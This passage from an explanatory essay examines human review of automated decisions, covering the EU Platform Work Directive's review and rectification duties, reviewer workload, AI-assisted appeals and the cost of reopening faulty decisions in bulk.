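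Few laws require an organisation to do all this. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), comes close. It covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and most of its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees.

Under Article 10, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. Article 11 gives the worker the right to request a review of decisions that an automated system made or supported, so a platform can't avoid the review by having a manager approve the software's recommendation. A representative, such as a union, can make the request on the worker's behalf if national law allows it. The platform must give a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of the request.

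If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. In either case, it must also take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean modifying the system or no longer using it. The directive makes this follow-up to an individual review a legal duty, whereas the UK draft only recommends monitoring. Even if no one complains, Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

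The duties apply only to decisions that infringe the worker's rights, and a courier might struggle to show that a merely unwise decision does so. The directive also doesn't specify whether the reviewer should decide afresh. The deadlines don't fit together well, because the two weeks for the reply run from the worker's request but the two weeks for rectification run from the original decision. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and she asks for a review on 11 March, the platform has until 25 March to reply, although it should have rectified any infringement by 15 March. National laws could clear this up.

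Member states had to adopt those laws by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on EUobserver's survey. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) notes that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't even published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company. A driver in Germany may therefore have to rely on the GDPR until Germany passes its own law.

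### How workload narrows a review

These deadlines affect how much a reviewer can do. Suppose a faulty update leads a delivery platform to suspend 1,000 couriers, and 400 of them ask for a review on the same day. As before, assume a fresh decision takes an hour and a data check takes ten minutes. Five people would need the full two weeks to make fresh decisions in all 400 cases, while one person could check all the data in about 67 hours and meet the deadline. A platform with one reviewer will be tempted to check only the data, even if the fault is in the software and every courier's data are accurate.

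The same pressure exists on a larger scale in content moderation, where platforms received 165 million complaints in two years. Spending two minutes on each would have occupied about 1,600 people full time. Article 20 doesn't require this, because it bars only *solely* automated decisions. A platform can have software sort the complaints and suggest answers while staff supervise, which lowers the cost of reviews but makes reviewers depend more on software.

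Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that human review can never keep up with automated decisions, because an organisation with enough people to review every decision properly could have had them make the decisions. This is a strong objection to having a person check everything, but a weaker one to review on request. The lender in the first example has to read 290 appeals rather than 10,000 refusals, though that workload is manageable only because 80 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants don't appeal.

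AI may change this by making appeals easier. The Los Angeles Times reports that after several denials, Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare cancer, got her insurer to approve a liver transplant with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. Complaints handled by the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own administration, rose 54 per cent to 3,490 in 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*, her office attributes part of the increase to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help.

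Suppose such tools lead 40 per cent of the lender's wrongly refused applicants to appeal, and 20 per cent of those correctly refused. The lender now receives 2,100 appeals instead of 290. Its reviewer corrects 140 wrong refusals, twice as many as before, but she also overturns 190 correct ones, so fresh decisions now add more errors than they remove. They also take 2,100 hours. The reversal rate halves to 16 per cent, although neither the model nor the reviewer has changed. The lender may respond by narrowing the review, which would miss more of the wrongly refused applicants.

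### Reopening cases without waiting for appeals

When many decisions share a fault, an organisation can sometimes save money by re-examining them all at once. Let *N* be the number of people affected and *a* the share who would appeal, and let each appeal cost *h* to handle. Waiting for appeals then costs *ahN*. Re-examining everyone costs a fixed amount *F*, for finding the cases and preparing the software, plus *c* for each case. Re-examination is cheaper if:

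*F* + *cN* < *ahN*

Suppose the lender discovers that a matching fault affected 400 refusals, all of them wrong. Waiting for appeals costs 4,800 euros if 20 per cent of the applicants appeal and each appeal costs 60 euros. Re-examining all 400 cases costs 4,400 euros if preparing the re-run costs 4,000 euros and each case adds one euro. At these rates, re-examination is cheaper once the fault affects about 364 cases.

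The saving is small, but the two choices affect applicants very differently. With the usual reviewer, waiting corrects 56 of the 400 refusals and leaves 344 uncorrected. If each of those 344 people loses just 100 euros, the total is 34,400 euros, which doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

The comparison also depends heavily on *a*. If only 1 per cent of the applicants would appeal, waiting costs the lender 60 cents per affected person, less than the one euro it costs to re-run a file. Re-examination then always costs more than waiting, however many people the fault affected. An organisation therefore has the least financial reason to reopen cases when the people affected rarely appeal, perhaps because its letters are unclear. In Michigan, where appeals had resolved only about 7 per cent of the fraud cases, it took political pressure to get cases reopened.

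Automatic re-examination suits faults that software can find and correct, such as a wrong cut-off or an entry that belongs to someone else. It works less well when the right answer depends on facts the organisation doesn't have. Michigan could identify every finding based on averaged wages, but it needed employers' weekly figures to establish what had happened, and employers often didn't supply them. The agency reversed those findings in the claimant's favour, which is reasonable when the alternative is to leave an unproven accusation of fraud in place. A lender can't approve loans on the same principle, but it can write to the affected applicants, explain what went wrong and ask for the missing document, such as an employment contract.
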